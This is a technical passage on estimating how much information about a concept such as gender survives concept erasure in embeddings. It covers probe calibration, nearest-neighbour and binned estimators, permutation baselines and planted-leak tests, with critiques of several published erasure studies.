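The last column doesn't change because poor calibration alters only the score's two values, which remain distinct and occupy the same two regions. An analyst who relied on the cross-entropy could mistake the probe's overconfidence for successful erasure.

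The analyst can recalibrate the probe by learning a correction to its probabilities from further data. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) tested five correction methods on normally distributed data with 2 to 20 dimensions, using TabPFN, a classifier for tabular data, and AutoGluon, which selects models automatically. With balanced classes and clean labels, TabPFN corrected by isotonic regression had an average error of about 0.3 percent of the label entropy. With 50 percent label noise, its error rose to 21 percent, compared with about 7 percent for two other correction methods. Recalibrating AutoGluon generally helped when there was a leak, meaning that the data carried information about the labels, but it sometimes produced a false leak when there was none.

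The formula that Gupta and colleagues print can easily produce a false leak. It averages the entropy of the predicted probabilities instead of the loss on the true labels, so it counts the probe's confidence as information even when that confidence is unjustified. Suppose there is no leak, the classes are equally common, and a probe assigns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to class 1 at random. The predicted entropy is h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, which gives a leak of 0.53 bits. Using the cross-entropy gives −0.74 bits, while the true information in the score is zero.

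The same formula appears in *Oncogenic PIK3CA corrupts growth factor signaling specificity*, a cell-biology paper. It uses the SLEMI software from *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses* (Jetka, Nienałtowski and colleagues, 2019), which fits a logistic regression to predict the signal a cell received from its response. If the regression has no penalty on its weights, the predicted entropy equals the cross-entropy on the data used for fitting. When there is no leak, using either one overestimates the information by about d/(2N) nats, where d is the number of coordinates and N is the number of biographies. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 biographies, the overestimate is about 0.06 bits.

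The probe's accuracy alone is even less informative. Gupta and colleagues describe a method that calculates the lowest and highest mutual information compatible with an error rate and takes the midpoint. If one of two classes makes up 30 percent of the data and there is no leak, a probe that always guesses the other class is wrong 30 percent of the time. That error rate is compatible with 0 to 0.28 bits, so the method reports 0.14 bits when the true value is 0. They propose the log-loss method partly to avoid such false positives.

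### Scaling, rotation and the choice of distance

Invertible maps leave the true leakage unchanged, but they can change the estimates greatly. In the exclusive-or example with 1,000 samples and k = 3, Ross's estimator gives about 0.95 bits on both coordinates together. If the analyst divides Z₁ by a million, Z₁ hardly affects any distance, and the nearest neighbours are the samples with similar values of Z₂. Since Z₂ alone is independent of the label, the average estimate falls to about zero, although the true leakage is still 1 bit.

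Analysts often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation to prevent this. Carrara and Ernst instead rescale the coordinates so that the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is the same in each. Both methods can enlarge a coordinate that varies little and contains only noise.

Rescaling doesn't correct a skewed distribution. Holmes and Nemenman drew 10,000 samples from two log-normal variables with a true mutual information of 0.322 bits, and the KSG estimate was far too low for every k they tried. They then replaced each value with the value of the same rank in a standard normal distribution. This largely removed the bias, and also worked when they spread each variable over three coordinates. For concept labels, the analyst must rank all the classes together, because ranking within each class would give each coordinate the same distribution in every class and erase the differences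 the analyst wants to measure.

Rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can change the largest coordinate difference, which KSG commonly uses as its distance. Rotation also changes the scores of individual coordinates. Rotating the exclusive-or example by 45 degrees replaces Z₁ and Z₂ with (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2. The sum tends to be far from zero when Z₁ and Z₂ have the same sign, and the difference tends to be far from zero when they have opposite signs. Each coordinate's score therefore rises from zero, to exactly 0.5 bits, while the score for the whole vector stays at 1 bit.

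A rotation can also make a leak harder to see in the coordinate scores. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1 on one of 768 coordinates, and every coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The informative coordinate carries 0.486 bits and the others carry none. If a rotation spreads the difference evenly over all 768 coordinates, each carries only 0.0009 bits. The highest score falls by a factor of about 500 and the sum of the scores rises to 0.72 bits, but a linear probe can still recover all 0.486 bits by adding up the coordinates.

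Probes can also be sensitive to scale. Many are trained with a penalty on large weights, and if an eraser shrinks a leaking direction by a factor of 1,000, the probe needs a weight 1,000 times as large to use it. Standardising the coordinates helps if the direction is a single coordinate. Otherwise, the analyst can rescale every direction to have the same variance, with a transformation calculated from the training data alone.

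None of these methods can detect a leak after certain transformations. Carrara and Ernst (2023) point out that a cryptographic hash of the variables retains the information about the class in principle, but that no known method can detect any of it in the output.

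## What do studies of concept erasure and concept leakage report?

Recent studies of concept erasure often define success as zero mutual information but report a figure that is easier to compute, usually one based on how well a probe predicts the concept. How many bits of mutual information this figure implies depends on the probe, the class frequencies and the assumptions about the representation.

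### Erasure with finitely many vectors

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that representations have finite support, meaning that only finitely many vectors can occur. It justifies this with word embeddings, since English has a finite number of words. It also assumes that no vector occurs in more than one concept group, so the original vector determines the concept, and the leakage before erasure is the full label entropy H(Y).

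For example, suppose there are four equally likely vectors, a and b in one group and c and d in the other. A vector's identity amounts to 2 bits, one of which is the concept. A perfect erasure function sends a and c to one output and b and d to another. The output then reveals nothing about the group but still gives 1 bit about the original vector X. In general, the paper shows that

I(Z;Y) ≥ I(Z;X) − H(X|Y)

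In the example, H(X|Y) is 1 bit, so an eraser that keeps 1.5 bits about the original vector must leak at least 0.5 bits about the concept.

As with text embeddings in general, the leakage stays at its maximum as long as the function maps distinct vectors to distinct values. If it sends a to 0 and c to 0.000001, and sends b and d to values that differ by a similar amount, the leakage is still 1 bit.

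This affects the paper's synthetic experiment, which places random points in three dimensions for each of two groups and draws 10,000 samples per group from those points. LEACE removes one direction. Two random points almost never differ only along that direction, so distinct points stay distinct and the true leakage after LEACE is still 1 bit. Any lower estimate is due to the limits of the classifier that produced it.

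Measuring preserved information in bits has a similar weakness. If all points in a group are equally likely, the paper allows any one-to-one pairing between the groups, including a random one. A random pairing preserves as many bits about the original vector as a careful one, but it could map a nurse's biography and a pilot's to the same output. For real embeddings, the paper instead measures how accurately a neural network can reconstruct the original vector.

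On real data, the method erased gender from GloVe vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings of online comments. Finite support describes GloVe reasonably well, because each word has one vector. It is less helpful for comments, because a new comment will usually have a vector outside the original set. The method also needs the probability of each vector, which the paper estimates with kernel densities.

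Simai and colleagues make a similar simplification. They state their entropy results for discrete representations, while their experiments use continuous ones.

### V-information

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* labels the leakage in its plots I(Z;A), where A is the concept, but the plotted quantity is V-information. This is the information that a chosen family of predictors, V, can extract:

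I_V(Z→Y) = lowest cross-entropy without Z − lowest cross-entropy with Z

Both minimums are over predictors in V. If V contains every possible function, the result is the mutual information. A smaller family gives the same value or a lower one, provided it includes a predictor that ignores Z and outputs the class frequencies.

In the running example, where one class is uniform on [−1, 1] and the other on [−2, 2], V-information is zero for linear probes and 0.311 bits for a family that can distinguish values inside ±1 from values outside. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase after processing the representation. For example, replacing Z with |Z| increases it for linear probes.

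The paper's V is scikit-learn's default neural network classifier, which has one hidden layer of 100 units. The paper calls the result a strong lower bound on mutual information. That holds for the best predictor on unlimited data, but on a finite sample the estimate can be too high if the network is scored on its own training data, or too low if training stops at a poor solution. The paper doesn't describe a held-out split for this calculation or a correction for sampling bias.

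In the plots for synthetic data, LEACE, INLP and DCA leaked much of the information about the concept but kept most of the other information. INLP repeatedly projects out directions that linear classifiers use, and DCA directly optimises approximations of the mutual information terms. Two nonlinear methods leaked little but lost much of the other information. The paper's own method leaked nothing and, when the two groups had equal distributions, kept as much of the other information as the theory allows.

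On the real embeddings, the paper's method also leaked less information about the concept than the other methods, and its reconstruction error was similar to that of the nonlinear methods. A V-information near zero on these embeddings only means that a small network extracted little information about the concept.

One of the two nonlinear methods, KRaM, came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) avoid estimating mutual information. KRaM instead pushes apart vectors with the same or similar labels while keeping the overall spread of the data roughly constant. They note that nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information are often biased in high dimensions.

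One measure of what survives erasure is the average share of a vector's k nearest neighbours that remain among its k nearest after erasure. With 10,000 vectors and k = 50, replacing the vectors with unrelated random ones would give a score of about 0.005, and leaving them unchanged would give 1. The score measures how well erasure preserves the representation's geometry, but it doesn't measure leakage.

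### Probe accuracy minus the majority rate

A simpler measure is a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, use this gap to compare erasure methods on activations from 13 language models for the concepts of gender, safety and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). Each of the 39 combinations of model and concept has 7,200 training, 2,400 validation and 2,400 test examples.

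The method trains a probe on the concept and changes each vector to make the probe less accurate, but only along directions in which nearby natural vectors vary. It repeats this many times, with a fresh probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then another linear step that reduces covariance differences between the classes. The final evaluation tests how well a new two-layer network can predict the concept.

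Avitan and colleagues also measure how much each method lowers accuracy on a second, related label, such as profession when the concept is gender. The table shows average gaps in percentage points for two limits on this drop. The averages leave out combinations where the drop exceeds the limit.

| Method | Gap, cost of at most 1 point | Gap, cost of at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 |
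| INLP | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The gap of 18.3 points shows how much information a nonlinear probe can still recover after linear erasure. If the classes were equally common in every combination, this gap would imply an average leakage of at least 0.10 bits.

The comparison with Obliviator, a nonlinear kernel-based eraser, is harder to interpret. According to one table in the paper, Obliviator stayed within the 1-point limit in all 39 combinations, but according to another, it did so in only 13.

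The gap of 0.0 for MANCE++ is smaller than one would expect even from perfect erasure. With 2,400 test examples and two equally common classes, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point and differs from 50 percent by about 0.8 points on average. In the paper, "at chance" means within half a point of 50 percent. Random guessing would meet this criterion only about 38 percent of the time, but MANCE++ met it in 35 of 39 combinations.

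There are two likely explanations. First, a probe that finds nothing may always predict the majority class, which gives a gap of exactly zero. Second, MANCE++ produces a sequence of erased representations, and the paper reports the one whose test accuracy is closest to the majority rate. The validation data only determine when to stop training the probes, so the choice of representation depends partly on chance errors in the test set.

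Avitan and colleagues also tested 40 facial attributes in images, using only 300 test images for each. With that many images, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. They acknowledge that their figures come from a fixed type of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

### What an accuracy gap means in bits

For two classes, an error rate e limits the possible leakage:

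H(Y) − h(e) ≤ I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y) − 2e

The lower limit holds for any classifier, but the upper limit holds only for a classifier with the lowest possible error rate, and an analyst who has trained a few probes can't know whether any of them has reached that rate.

Simai and colleagues test several kinds of probe. The main one is a five-layer network, which they train three times, reporting the highest accuracy. This guards against underestimating leakage because of one poor training run. But they train each eraser with five random seeds and report results for the seed with the best trade-off between erasure and task accuracy, which favours runs whose leakage looks low by chance.

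They then try to predict the concept from the erased BERT vectors with a four-layer network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The concepts are gender in Bias in Bios and a dialect-based proxy for race in two collections of tweets. The table uses the most accurate of these three additional probes and does not account for sampling error.

| Data set | Majority rate | Best additional probe | Least leakage (bits) | Most leakage if no classifier is better (bits) |
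|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 53.7% | 56.8% | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| DIAL-Mention | 50.1% | 57.3% | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 63.1% | 64.1% | 0.008 | 0.23 |

DIAL-Sentiment has the smallest accuracy gap but the highest upper limit on leakage. Even a gap of zero would allow about 0.21 bits. This would happen if 26 percent of the vectors occurred only in the majority class, and so revealed the label with certainty, while the two classes were equally likely among the rest. The best classifier would then be right 63 percent of the time, the same as always guessing the majority class.

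The same thing happens in the running example if the narrow class makes up 10 percent of the data. The wide class is then more likely at every value of Z, so the best classifier always guesses "wide". Its gap is zero, but the leakage is 0.093 bits.

Leakage estimates also depend on the choice of probe. On DIAL-Mention, the four-layer network was 2.8 points above the majority rate and the nearest-neighbour classifier was 7.2 points above it. These results imply leakage of at least about 0.002 and 0.015 bits, respectively, so an evaluation that used only the network would have missed most of the detectable leak. The same concern applies to MANCE, which trains its eraser against one neural network and evaluates it with another.

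Simai and colleagues also test independence directly, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC compares similarities between vectors with similarities between labels, and with suitable kernels its true value is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. They ran the test on 20 separate subsamples at a 5 percent significance level, so chance alone would produce about one rejection. The table shows how often the test rejected independence for the erased vectors.

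| Data set | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Before erasure, the HSIC test rejected independence in every subsample. Erasure clearly weakened the dependence but didn't remove it. On DIAL-Sentiment, all three additional probes were within 1 point of the majority rate, so their accuracy gave little sign of this dependence. HSIC isn't measured in bits, so the test detects a leak but doesn't show how large it is.

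Another of their experiments shows that probe accuracy can change when the information does not. They changed a language model's activations with an affine map designed to steer the model away from toxic text. New probes trained on the changed activations detected toxicity with 71.3 percent accuracy. After the researchers inverted the map, another set of new probes reached 84.9 percent.

The map is invertible, so the true leakage was the same in both cases, but the lower bound from the probes rose from 0.14 to 0.39 bits. If the analyst had reported only the first accuracy, the map would have seemed to erase part of the concept.

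### Balanced probe accuracy

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, correct for unequal class frequencies differently. They calculate the share of each concept class that a probe identifies correctly and average the shares to get the balanced accuracy. Their leakage score is

Leak = 2 · balanced accuracy − 1

This score is 0 for a probe that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect probe, whatever the class frequencies. They call erasure strong if the score is below 0.1, which means a balanced accuracy below 55 percent.

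Pont and Garth's main comparison uses a linear probe, so the score can miss nonlinear leaks. They acknowledge this limitation and add nonlinear probes in an appendix.

A less obvious problem is that they balance the score but not the probe's training. If the narrow class in the running example makes up 10 percent of the data, a probe trained without class weights learns to predict "wide" everywhere, even if it can use nonlinear functions. It classifies all of the wide class correctly and none of the narrow one, so the score is zero. A probe trained with equal class weights would predict "narrow" between −1 and 1, correctly classifying all of the narrow class and half of the wide one, for a score of 0.5.

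One of their data sets, Waterbirds, shows how this could affect a real evaluation. It combines pictures of land birds and waterbirds with land or water backgrounds, and the background is the concept to erase. In the training set, 95 percent of birds appear on the matching background, but in the test set half do, so bird type and background are unrelated there.

Suppose the erased vector contains only a guess of the bird type, which is right for 75 percent of birds in each combination of type and background. In the training set, a guess of "waterbird" raises the probability of a water background from 26 to 48 percent. Land is still the more likely background, so an unweighted probe always predicts "land" and scores zero, even though the guess carries 0.10 bits of information about the background. In the test set, the guess carries no information about the background.

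A low test score is therefore correct for the test population, but it doesn't show that the background would also be hard to predict from the vectors in a population like the training set. Here, that difficulty depends on the association between task and concept as well as on the class frequencies.

Pont and Garth held this score below 0.1 and found that first separating the concept from the task improved the erasers they tested. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by an average of 21.89 percentage points across four data sets. This comparison measures how well the methods preserve the task at a given level of linear leakage, but they may still leave different amounts of mutual information.

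During optimisation, their method instead uses the loss of the best constant prediction minus the loss of a fitted linear probe. With cross-entropy loss, this difference estimates V-information for linear probes. It is in units of information, unlike the balanced score they report, but it can also miss nonlinear leaks.

### How the studies compare

None of these studies estimates the remaining information with bins or with Ross's nearest-neighbour estimator. They all rely mainly on probes.

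| Study | Representation | Concept label | Estimator | Class balance | Protection against bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, synthetic data | Points in three dimensions, finite support | Two groups | V-information from a small neural network | 10,000 samples per group | None described |
| The same paper, real data | GloVe and OpenAI embeddings | Gender; religion in six groups | V-information from a small neural network | Not reported | None described |
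| Avitan and colleagues, text | Activations from 13 language models | Gender, safety, sycophancy | Neural network accuracy minus majority rate | Majority rate subtracted | Separate test set, but also used to choose the erased representation |
| Simai and colleagues, main probes | Codes of 512 numbers learned from language model embeddings | Gender; dialect as a proxy for race | Accuracy of several probe types | Majority rates of 50.1 to 63.1% | Highest accuracy of three training runs; separate independence test |
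| Pont and Garth | 128 principal components of image or text embeddings | Background, gender, dialect | Balanced accuracy of a linear probe, rescaled | Both classes count equally in the score | Settings chosen on training and validation data |

The figures in this table can't be ranked against each other because a gap of 5 percentage points, a balanced score of 0.1 and a V-information of 0.1 bits are different quantities. With two equally common classes, the first two both mean 55 percent accuracy, which guarantees only 0.007 bits of leakage.

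### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Research on concept bottleneck models uses "leakage" differently. These models first predict named concepts, such as whether a bird has webbed feet, and then use only those predictions for the final task, such as naming the species. The predictions are supposed to contain information about the concepts, so leakage here means information they contain about the task that the true concepts don't provide.

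Suppose there are four equally common species, two with webbed feet and two without. The true concept gives 1 bit of information about the species. But the model might predict webbed feet with a probability of 0.9 for one web-footed species and 0.8 for the other, and use 0.2 and 0.1 for the remaining two. The predicted probability then identifies the species and carries 2 bits. The extra bit is leakage in this sense:

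I(predicted concept; species) − I(true concept; species) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

Someone who reads the probabilities as "yes" or "no" would not notice the leakage. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a person replaces a probability of 0.8 with a confident "yes", the model may name the wrong species even though the correction was right.

Estimating this leakage again involves a continuous variable and a discrete label. If the prediction is split into two bins at 0.5, the estimate misses the extra bit. With many bins, sampling bias can create a false leak, because the continuous prediction needs many more bins than the true concept. For example, with 5,000 birds from 10 species, the leading-order bias is about 0.038 bits for a prediction with 30 bins and 0.001 bits for a two-valued concept, assuming every species can fall in every bin. Subtracting one estimate from the other leaves a false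 leak of about 0.036 bits.

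## How can a small leak be told from estimator error?

After a successful erasure, the true leakage is at or near zero, so the estimator's error can be larger than the leak. An estimate of 0.02 bits may come from a real leak, from sampling bias or from chance. To find out which, the analyst can measure on new texts, shuffle the labels, vary the sample size and settings, and plant leaks of known size.

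### Measuring on texts the eraser has not seen

Suppose a developer fits LEACE to 10,000 embeddings with 768 coordinates and two classes. Making the class means of these vectors equal removes the chance difference in this sample along with the true one. The direction LEACE removes is therefore slightly wrong for the population, where a small difference remains. If the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, and their means were far apart before erasure, the remaining leak is about

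(d − 1) / (2N) nats

where d is the number of coordinates and N the number of vectors used for fitting. Here that is 0.055 bits. With 256,000 vectors it would be 0.002 bits.

A linear probe can't detect this leak on the fitting sample, and a permutation test there gives seemingly strong but misleading evidence of perfect erasure. Shuffling the labels makes the class means differ by chance, so the probe extracts about 0.055 bits on average. With the real labels it extracts zero, less than in any shuffle, and it would do so however much information leaked in new texts.

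The analyst needs separate datasets for fitting the eraser, training the probe and measuring the leak. All texts by one author should go into the same dataset, or the probe may learn to recognise authors instead of gender.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation baseline shows what the estimator reports when there is no leak. The analyst assigns the existing labels to the vectors at random, computes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

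p = (1 + number of shuffles with an estimate at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is as likely as any shuffled one if Z and Y are independent. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Shuffling the labels leaves the vectors and the class counts unchanged, so the baseline includes the effects of repeated values and of a rare class. The test is valid even if the estimator is badly biased. In the zero-inflated ReLU example, where the leak is 0.067 bits, Ross's estimator with ties left in place averages about −2.9 bits for both real and shuffled labels, but the real estimate is about 0.03 bits higher on average. The test can still detect the leak, though this difference is less than half the leak's true size.

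Any choice that depends on the labels must be repeated in every shuffle. An analyst who reports the highest score among 768 coordinates should compare it with the highest score from each shuffle. Testing each coordinate separately at the 5 percent level would produce about 38 false detections. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* handles a similar problem in recordings over time by counting a neuron as informative only if the real estimate exceeds the largest value from 100 shuffles anywhere in the time window.

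A probe trained on separate data doesn't need retraining for each shuffle, because it is a fixed function of the vectors being measured.

### Why subtracting the baseline can remove too much

Subtracting the average shuffled estimate from the original estimate can understate the leak in a finite sample, because the estimate can have a larger bias with shuffled labels than with real ones. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* describes this correction, using 500 shuffles, and notes that the corrected estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows.

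In the running example, the outer bins add no bias with the real labels because they contain only class 1 samples. Shuffling spreads both classes across all the bins, so every bin adds bias. With 1,000 samples and 256 bins, subtracting the shuffled average of 0.184 bits from the real average of 0.403 bits gives 0.219 bits, below the true leakage of 0.311 bits.

When a leak is weak, both classes usually occur in every bin, so the two biases are nearly equal and the subtraction works well. This is consistent with *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, which reports that the correction slightly underestimated high information and was less biased when the true information was low.

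*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* suggests making use of shuffle subtraction's tendency to overcorrect. In its simulations of the information that two neurons carry about a stimulus, quadratic extrapolation mostly left a small upward error and shuffle subtraction a small downward one. With enough samples, the two results roughly bracket the true value. If one method gives 0.02 bits and the other −0.01, the choice of correction affects the estimate more than the leak does.

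### Repeated authors and words

Ordinary shuffling is valid only if the texts are independent observations. Suppose 100 authors each wrote 10 texts, and each author's texts form a tight cluster in the representation, at a position unrelated to gender. A text's three nearest neighbours are then by the same author and have the same gender label, so Ross's estimate is close to 1 bit. Shuffling the 1,000 labels individually gives texts by the same author different labels, and the estimate falls to about zero. The resulting p-value of 0.001 wrongly suggests a gender leak, when the texts are clustered only by author.

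The analyst should instead shuffle the labels by group, giving all of one author's texts the label of another author. If the authors wrote different numbers of texts, swapping labels only between authors with the same number keeps the class counts unchanged. In this example, the shuffled estimates are then also close to 1 bit, so the false detection disappears.

When the estimate is near its maximum for every labelling of the authors, a permutation test can't detect a real leak. Drawing one text per author before estimating solves this and makes it clear that the sample contains 100 independent people. With only six authors, three in each class, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two classes doesn't change the estimate, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1.

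Static word vectors need the same treatment if labels are assigned to words rather than to individual occurrences, because a thousand occurrences of one word then count as a single observation.

### Error bars from subsets

A p-value doesn't say how precise the estimate is. Bootstrapping would create duplicates, so Holmes and Nemenman get error bars from the same non-overlapping subsets that they use to choose k, usually splitting the data into 1 to 10 of them. If σₙ² is the variance among the estimates from n subsets, then σₙ²/n estimates the variance for the full sample. Their best combination gives more weight to larger n:

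σ² = Σ (n − 1) · σₙ²/n  ÷  Σ (n − 1)

The version printed in their appendix has an extra factor of N. If one treats the different splits as independent, the standard error σ is uncertain by about 10 percent with n from 2 to 10. They advise against averaging over many random splits with the same n, because those splits reuse the same data and only seem to add precision.

Holmes and Nemenman rule out bias only if the average estimate stays stable over roughly a tenfold range of subset sizes. But the average over n subsets is about as noisy as the full-data estimate, so this check can't reveal a bias much smaller than the error bar.

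With a concept label, the analyst has to change several things:

- Split each class separately, so that every subset has the same class proportions. With a class of 10 samples, ten subsets would contain one each, and Ross's estimator would have no neighbour to use. The smallest class therefore limits n.
- Keep groups together. *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) does the equivalent for recordings by taking continuous stretches of time, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring data points.
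- Don't use the formula for binned estimates near zero. With no leak, 2N · Î follows a chi-square distribution that doesn't depend on N, so the variance falls with 1/N² instead of 1/N. Using subsets from n = 2 to 10 would make the error bar about 2.7 times too large. The spread of the shuffled estimates is a better guide there.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) adapts this approach to estimators based on neural networks. The method also uses 1 to 10 subsets, but extrapolates the averages along a straight line to an infinite sample. If the points don't lie on a line, the analyst should report that the estimation failed. In one test, the two 784-pixel images in each pair had only their digit in common, which is about 3.3 bits of information. From 16,384 pairs, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

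Abdelaleem and colleagues regard modest underestimation as a minor concern, because it shrinks with more data and because false positives do more harm in science. In an erasure audit, however, underestimation is the more harmful error, because it can lead a developer to release vectors that reveal gender.

### Looking for a stable range

The analyst should also vary k or the number of bins. In the running example, Ross's estimates are stable at small k and fall only when the neighbourhoods become too wide.

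Raw binned estimates may have no such range. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* reports that they often keep rising with the number of bins because the bias grows too. Comparing each estimate with the shuffled average for the same number of bins is more informative. If the difference stays near zero for 5, 20 and 80 bins, there is no sign of a leak at those resolutions. The analyst should choose the main setting before looking at the real labels, since picking the most reassuring result afterwards would make the test meaningless.

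### Planting a known leak

An estimator that always returns zero would pass every test on shuffled labels, and real estimators can come close to doing this. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, paired raw images of digits so that the images shared a known amount of information. One neural estimator, MINE-NWJ, had an error of 0.00 nats when the images shared no information, but an error of 0.41 nats when they shared 0.5 nats.

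The analyst therefore needs data with a known leak. The easiest approach is to keep the real vectors, which preserves the sample size, dimension, correlations and repeated values, and generate new labels. To plant the running example, the analyst picks a coordinate and finds the quarter of vectors whose values on it are farthest from its median. The analyst labels all of these as class 1, along with a random third of the other vectors, and labels the rest as class 0. The classes are then equally common, and the leak is 0.311 bits. For other class frequencies, the analyst changes the proportions in the two regions and calculates the leak from them.

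Keeping each planted label with probability a, and otherwise drawing a new one at the class frequencies, makes the leak smaller. For small a, the leak is approximately 0.24a² bits, so keeping 20 percent of the labels gives about 0.01 bits. The same dilution works for the zero-inflated example, where a unit is zero for 45 percent of texts. Before dilution, two thirds of the zeros and 4/11 of the positive activations get the label 0. After dilution, the leak is about 0.066a² bits.

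The analyst then generates many labellings for each leak size, runs the whole procedure on each, and records how often p falls below 0.05. The detection limit is the smallest leak found in, say, 80 percent of the runs. The following limits are approximate, calculated for one coordinate, 1,000 samples and two equally common classes.

| Planted leak | Estimator | Detection limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
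| Running example | 8 equal-count bins | 0.010 |
| Running example | 4 equal-count bins | 0.024 |
| Running example | Ross, k = 3 | about 0.05 |
| Zero-inflated example | Two bins: zero or positive | 0.006 |
| Zero-inflated example | Ross with tiny noise, k = 3 | about 0.05 |

Ross's estimator is the worst at detecting a small leak, although it measures a large one more accurately than most choices of bins. With k = 3, its estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.02 bits when there is no leak. A few wide bins give less variable estimates because they average over many more samples. Their relative advantage grows with more data, because the limit falls as 1/N for a fixed number of bins but only as 1/√N for Ross's estimator at fixed k. With 98,000 samples, the limit is 0.0001 bits in the first row and 0.005 bits in the third. An analyst can reasonably use wide bins, or a large k, to test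 for a leak and a small k to measure it.

Wide bins can miss a leak that is concentrated in a few texts. In one case from the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, Z is a whole-number label plus uniform noise. With two labels, 0 and 1, and noise between 0 and w, a fraction 1/w of the values occur with only one label, so the leak is 1/w bits. Their formula gives the same result in nats, but for two labels it only covers w up to 3, and at w = 3 the leak is still 0.33 bits. At w = 100, the leak is 0.01 bits. Eight equal-count bins keep only 0.0003 bits of it, so the test would detect the leak hardly more often than it raises a false alarm.

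The benchmark also gives a formula for mixtures, which needs more care. If component j has probability πⱼ and mutual information Iⱼ, the total is

I = Σ πⱼ · Iⱼ + H(π)

The formula requires that the components don't overlap in either variable, so that either Z or Y alone reveals the component. The ReLU example fails this condition because its zeros and positive activations are separate in Z, but both occur with both labels. The formula would give h(0.45) ≈ 0.993 bits, about 15 times the true value of 0.067. With a two-valued label, the condition holds for two components only if each has its own label, and then the leak is H(Y). For mixed coordinates with overlapping labels, the split into zero and positive values gives the right answer.

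### An invented case

The numbers in this case are invented, but they are consistent with the approximations above.

A developer downloads a linear eraser fitted to 200,000 biographies and applies it to 768-dimensional vectors from 10,000 other biographies, each about a different person and by a different author. Thirty percent of these are about women. The developer trains a logistic regression to predict gender from 6,000 of the erased vectors, then computes its log-odds for the other 4,000, which come from 1,200 biographies of women and 2,800 of men. The entropy of the gender label, H(Y), is 0.881 bits. The developer chose 10 equal-count bins and 999 shuffles in advance, and tries other numbers of bins as a check.

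| Bins | Estimate (bits) | Average after shuffling (bits) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.0041 | 0.0034 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.0075 | 0.0070 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.0139 | 0.0142 | 0.54 |

The estimate rises fifteenfold from the first row to the last, but the shuffled average rises with it. Someone who used 80 bins without the shuffled baseline would have reported a leak of 0.014 bits.

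Ross's estimator with k = 3 gives −0.004 bits on the same scores. The standard deviations among 2, 5 and 10 subsets are 0.011, 0.022 and 0.029 bits. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.009 bits, so this estimate is also compatible with zero. The averages over the subsets show no drift.

Next, the developer plants leaks of different sizes in all 10,000 vectors, with 100 runs for each size. In each run, the label probabilities change gradually along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and the developer retrains the probe.

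| Planted leak (bits) | Runs with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 29 |
| 0.02 | 88 |
| 0.04 | 100 |

Interpolation gives a detection limit of about 0.018 bits. If the developer had planted the leaks directly in the probe's score, the limit would have been about 0.003 bits. Most of the difference comes from training the probe. With 6,000 texts and 768 coordinates, the probe finds the right direction only roughly, and at the detection limit its score keeps about a sixth of the leaked information.

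The planted leaks also give a 95 percent upper limit of about 0.013 bits on the real leak, assuming it is of the same kind as the planted ones. When a planted leak is larger than that, fewer than 5 percent of the runs give an estimate as low as the 0.0014 bits estimated from the real data.

Finally, the developer plants the running example in one symmetrically distributed coordinate, with women as the class with the wider spread. The leak is 0.31 bits, more than a third of H(Y). The test detects it in 6 of 100 runs, about as often as it would raise a false alarm, because a linear probe can't use a difference in spread.

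### Why a failure to detect is not an upper limit

The 0.018-bit limit applies only to leaks that change gradually along one direction. As the last experiment shows, the same probe can miss a leak of another shape that is many times larger, so "not detected" does not mean "less than 0.018 bits". A nonlinear probe might detect the difference in width, but it would miss leaks of other shapes, and the analyst can only test for shapes that someone thought to plant.

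Estimators can also underestimate a large leak when it is spread across many relationships that are each too weak to detect. In one experiment by Abdelaleem and colleagues, two variables, each with 500 coordinates, shared 4 bits of information, divided among 500 relationships of 0.008 bits. Even with about 100,000 samples, the estimates stayed far below 4 bits.

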